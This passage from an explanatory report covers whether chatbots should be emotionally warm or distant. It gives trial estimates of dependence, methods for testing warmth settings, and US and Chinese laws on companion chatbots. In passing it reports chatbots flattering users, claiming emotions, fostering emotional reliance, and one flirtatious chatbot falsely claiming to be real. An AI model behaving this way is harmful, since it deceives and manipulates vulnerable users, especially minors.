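A cold chatbot would therefore produce about 43 fewer cases of the dependence pattern, in which people like the chatbot less but grow sadder about stopping. This estimate is very uncertain, because the one-sided test's p-value of 0.025 corresponds to a conventional 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 87 fewer cases.

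The Japanese trial's odds ratio of 1.23 describes how quickly the difference between the two groups grew, as explained earlier, so it can't be used to estimate how many more users would take part each week if replies were sympathetic. For a course in which half the users take part each week, applying the ratio would raise the odds from 1 to 1.23 and wrongly suggest participation of about 55% (1.23 ÷ 2.23), or roughly 50 more participants per 1,000.

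The attendance figures reported by So and colleagues are a better basis. Subtracting the share of people who attended at least three sessions with neutral replies from the share with sympathetic ones gives the extra attenders per 1,000:

(0.475 − 0.398) × 1,000 ≈ 77

The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 8 to 146 people.

Subtracting 43 from 77 doesn't show that warmth benefits 34 more people than it harms, because the figures come from different trials that measured different outcomes. One trial studied British adults who were paid to chat with a modern language model, and the other studied Japanese adults taking an online course with much older software. The outcomes, attending a third session and missing a chatbot, aren't opposites, and the same person could do both. Neither the difference in attendance nor the difference in missing the chatbot came with a measurable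 difference in mental health.

Even if both figures had come from one trial, someone would still have to decide how much each outcome matters. With 77 extra attenders and 43 extra cases of the dependence pattern, warmth would be worthwhile only if one such case were less than about 1.8 times (77 ÷ 43) as bad as one person leaving the course early. Patients and company executives might judge that differently.

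The two trials also tested different design choices. A designer might avoid much of the trade-off by leaving out the simulated emotion and self-disclosure used in the British trial and keeping the sympathetic messages and advice used in the Japanese one.

### How to test a setting

Long simulated conversations are a sensible first test, since tests of single replies miss many failures. For the example above, a simulated user could say in the first message that only the chatbot understands them, then say it again after rejecting every suggestion for ten messages. Another simulated user could ask the chatbot to talk like a partner. The designer should run each conversation many times, because the same model can give different replies to the same message.

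A designer needs more than one benchmark, because a change that improves one score may lower another. A companionship benchmark such as CompanionBench can detect cold refusals, while the therapy-safety tests described earlier check for collusion and boundary violations. Human reviewers should also read some of the conversations, since a model that scores replies may give high scores to stock sympathy.

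The next step is a large randomised trial in which the two versions differ in only one design choice. If 21% of people show a pattern of dependence with one version and 25.3% with the other, a trial needs about 1,500 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a company tries a new personality on 100 users and sees no increase in dependence, it could easily have missed one of this size.

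User ratings can also miss effects. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot. The empathetic version tended to do better on step counts and trust, but the least empathetic one was rated highly for engagement. The researchers suggest that people may benefit from empathy without consciously noticing the difference. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason to measure what people do as well as how they rate the chatbot.

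A designer who surveys only the people who keep using a chatbot will miss those who quit. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 2,539 people joined and only 981 finished. Some who left may have found the chatbot useless, and others may have stopped because they disliked how much they were using it.

Researchers can measure dependence with a scale like the one in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, which includes anxiety about separation. But a strong bond may not be harmful, so they should also ask about sleep, time with friends and whether the person can cope without the chatbot.

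*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) recommends recording separation distress during an actual interruption rather than asking people to imagine one. It also checks whether the relationship outlasts the first few weeks of novelty, whether the person seeks contact voluntarily, and whether they say the relationship matters to them. For a chatbot, researchers could announce a three-day pause and see what people do instead. They would need to provide other support and exclude anyone at risk of suicide.

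Studies should also continue after people stop using the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues took the four-week group's final measurements on its last day, so their results can't show how long the sadness lasted. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial of a single chatbot session that measured distress again after seven days and in an exploratory questionnaire at one month. A trial of warmth could do the same and ask whether people had replaced the chatbot with a friend, a therapist or another chatbot.

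### Should warmth depend on the user?

The simplest way to adjust warmth is by age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. Adolescents in the American study preferred the chatbot that said it cared, so their preferences alone are a poor guide to safety. But a system that misjudges a user's age can patronise an adult or remove protection from a child.

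Diagnosis is harder to use. The association considers people with OCD, delusional thinking or little social contact to be at particular risk. But someone with OCD may need the chatbot to stop reassuring them, while an isolated person may need help finding company. Many users have no diagnosis or won't disclose one, so a designer might be tempted to infer it from their messages.

Such guesses would often be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have OCD, and a detector identifies 90% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 45 people with OCD and 95 without it, so about two thirds of its warnings would be false. The association also wants a right to "mental privacy", which would protect data that AI can use to infer people's mental state without their knowledge.

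Attachment style is an even weaker basis for setting warmth. The theory of therapeutic distance has limited support with human therapists, and students high in avoidance did no worse with Kai than other students. Researchers can measure attachment with a questionnaire at the start, as the breakup trial did, and check whether a warmer version helps some groups more than others. Until then, an app that turns cold because it has classified someone as anxious could confirm that person's fear of rejection.

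Responding to what the user does is safer than trying to classify them. A chatbot can notice that someone has asked the same question ten times tonight without diagnosing OCD, and it can ask whether they want advice or would rather talk first without classifying their attachment style. If it misreads the situation, the user can correct it in the next message, which is much harder when a hidden label has changed the chatbot's whole manner.

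## Do laws and regulators already require distance?

Laws and regulators only partly require emotional distance. US laws in force in December 2026 mostly require companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, refer suicidal users to help, and avoid passing the chatbot off as a therapist. An affectionate chatbot can meet all of these requirements. Laws that start in 2027, most notably in New York and California, will restrict affection, but mainly to protect minors.

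### What is in force now

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares companion chatbot laws in twelve US states. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine start in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services.

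New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The company must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. It must do so when a conversation begins, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell adults that a chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and suggest that they take a break.

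Neither law forbids a chatbot from claiming to have feelings. An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have required a notice that the chatbot is "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law left out that wording, so a chatbot can display the required notice and then write "I missed you so much today."

| Law | Start | Rule closest to emotional distance | Main target |
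|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | November 2025 | "Not human" notice at the start and every three hours | Disclosure and crises |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Notice if users could be misled; three-hourly reminder for known minors | Disclosure and crises |
| Nevada AB 406 | July 2025 | No AI built to provide therapy | Unlicensed care |
| Illinois therapy law | August 2025 | No therapeutic decisions by AI | Unlicensed care |
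| Utah mental health chatbot law | 2025 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | Disclosure and credentials |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | July 2026 | No posing as a licensed mental health professional | Credentials |
| China's interim measures | July 2026 | Limits on content that could provoke extreme emotions in minors | Emotional interaction |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | No claiming to be human, to users of any age | Disclosure, crises and minors |
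| New York S9051B | January 2027 | No claimed emotions, implied relationships or flattery with minors | Closeness |
| California SB 1119 | July 2027 | Measures against claimed emotions, flattery and emotional reliance in minors | Closeness and crises |

China's rules apply to services that offer sustained, human-like emotional interaction, according to Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026). They therefore target emotional relationships with machines, whereas most American laws in force target deception or crises. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that such services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits.

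According to Latham & Watkins, companies must also assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the growing risks of these services.

### Bans on AI therapy

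At least eight states have separate laws on chatbots that offer mental health care or claim they can. Tobey and colleagues list Nevada, Utah and Illinois as the first three, followed by Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont.

The Nevada Legislature's *AB406* bans AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. It also bars AI companies from claiming that their system is a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist. Illinois prohibits the use of AI for therapeutic decisions but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supplementary support, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). HeplerBroom advises that self-help products in Illinois may not claim to provide therapy.

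These laws regulate who may provide treatment, regardless of how warm or distant a chatbot is. Nevada's law would prohibit a neutral program that treats panic disorder but allow an effusive one that only offers company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* states that its purpose is to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers", including unregulated AI.

The bans also affect some products more than others. Under Nevada's law, Therabot, the chatbot from the Dartmouth trial, would probably count as "specifically programmed" for therapy, but a general assistant probably wouldn't, even if someone describes their panic attacks to it every night. The ban could therefore lead people to switch from an app built for therapy to an assistant that nobody designed or tested as a treatment.

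Developers can also offer a chatbot as a federally regulated medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, and the agency's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. California's SB 1119 will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat minors. It will exempt chatbots that are designed for that purpose, regulated by the FDA as medical devices, and covered by federal health privacy law.

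That exception concerns the treatment a chatbot may offer. It doesn't lift the same law's restrictions on flattery or claims of emotion, so a therapy chatbot for teenagers would have to be federally regulated and also follow those restrictions.

### A distant chatbot may escape the law

Whether New York's companion law applies to a chatbot depends partly on how the chatbot interacts with users. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters.

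A therapy app that remembers a user's panic attacks and asks each morning how they feel could well meet this definition. But if the app waits for the user to mention feelings, its maker can argue that it isn't a companion. If that argument succeeds, the app would need neither the reminders nor the law's protocol for suicidal users. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make chatbots more distant, but people who confide in those chatbots may have less protection.

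General assistants are harder to classify. New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, which gives the maker of an assistant a possible defence. California excludes only chatbots that people use solely for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. An assistant that also discusses a user's divorce doesn't fit that exclusion, so SB 243 probably covers it if it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship.

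Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoid some of this uncertainty by covering any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

### What changes for minors in 2027

Most of the twelve companion laws add protections for minors, generally including measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, spells these out in unusual detail. The law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death.

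The text published by CalMatters (2026) covers most of the nine design choices that make up emotional distance. From July 2027, companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- expressing romantic interest
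- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently.

The rules also require push notifications and memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, though they allow some memory for users aged 16 or over. They set default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change.

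*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that a company must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the law's text, however, if the threat is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors. California laws normally take effect on January 1, so there may be six months in 2027 when neither the old reminder nor its replacement is required.

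The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), signed on October 28, is stricter and takes effect sooner, on January 1. It applies to nearly any generative AI system that holds a conversation, so it can cover general assistants. For minors, it bans output that suggests the system has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user, as well as flattery, emotional appeals and anything framed as the chatbot's personal opinion. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

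Both laws could make chatbots more distant for adults too. In New York, a company may offer the banned features only to users whose age it has checked. In California, a company that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone most of the protections for children.

The bans on claiming emotions fit the evidence from earlier trials, but New York also bans unprompted emotional questions or content that go beyond a direct response to the user. If a 14-year-old asks for help wording a message to friends who have stopped speaking to her, replying "That sounds lonely. Are you all right?" might break the law, because she asked only about the message. But a reply that ignored her loneliness could seem dismissive.

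*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes similar doubts raised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that," this might be encouragement or banned flattery. The definition covers output "at any point" in a conversation, so it is unclear whether one stray sentence could make a company liable. California's requirement of reasonable measures is more forgiving. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, calls New York's law deeply flawed and argues that it could restrict tutoring and homework tools.

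Limits on memory create another difficulty. In New York, a chatbot may not use what a minor told it about their health or personal life more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The same rule could stop a chatbot from taking last night's mention of self-harm into account. California avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. Memory had little effect on attachment in the British trial, so New York may be giving up a useful safeguard for little benefit.

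### The case for reminders

The "not human" notice is the most common legal tool, and its simplest justification is honesty. A clear notice might help someone who believes a chatbot's claim that it is real. The man whom a flirtatious chatbot invited to meet seems to have believed such a claim.

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores makes a different argument in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He accepts that users know they are talking to an AI, but says they "start to treat it like it is a human". In his view, a reminder interrupts this before an emotional attachment develops.

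### Why reminders may do little, or do harm

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University dispute this in a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite several studies in which people knew their chatbot companion wasn't human and still became strongly attached to it. Users in the Woebot trial likewise bonded with a program that doesn't pose as a person.

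Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or repeat what they say to others. Confiding usually makes people feel closer to the listener. A teenager who is hesitating over a secret might decide to share it after being reminded that nobody is there.

In the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, the researchers also argue that reminding lonely people that a chatbot isn't human could distress them by making them feel lonelier. They mention a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. They expect reminders to be less harmful when the conversation is less emotional.

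The commentary's best-supported point is that users already know they are talking to an AI and become attached anyway, but Bores had already conceded that they know. He claims that an interruption slows attachment, which studies of users' beliefs don't test. The commentary's prediction that reminders lead people to confide more and then become more attached is also untested, and one young person's last message is not enough to establish that a reminder contributed to the death.

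If interruptions help, a three-hour interval is still too long to affect most people. Even the loneliest students in the trial of Kai used it for only about two hours a week. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night would see New York's opening notice but never the reminder meant to interrupt a long conversation. Some states require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), but most conversations would end before the first one appeared.

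The notice also doesn't address the belief that a chatbot has feelings, which the warm versions in the British trial encouraged. A user can read "You are not communicating with a human" and still think the chatbot is a conscious machine that loves them. A ban on claims of emotion addresses the source of that belief without interrupting users.

Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. They don't propose abandoning reminders. New York's law leaves room for such experiments because it sets the maximum interval between notices but not their exact wording. A company could randomly assign users to a standard banner or to a sentence that fits the conversation, such as "I'm an AI, so I can't sit with you tonight. Is there someone who could?" It could also compare reminders sent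 at fixed times with ones sent earlier, during a calmer part of the conversation, and check a month later whether users felt lonelier or had become more dependent.
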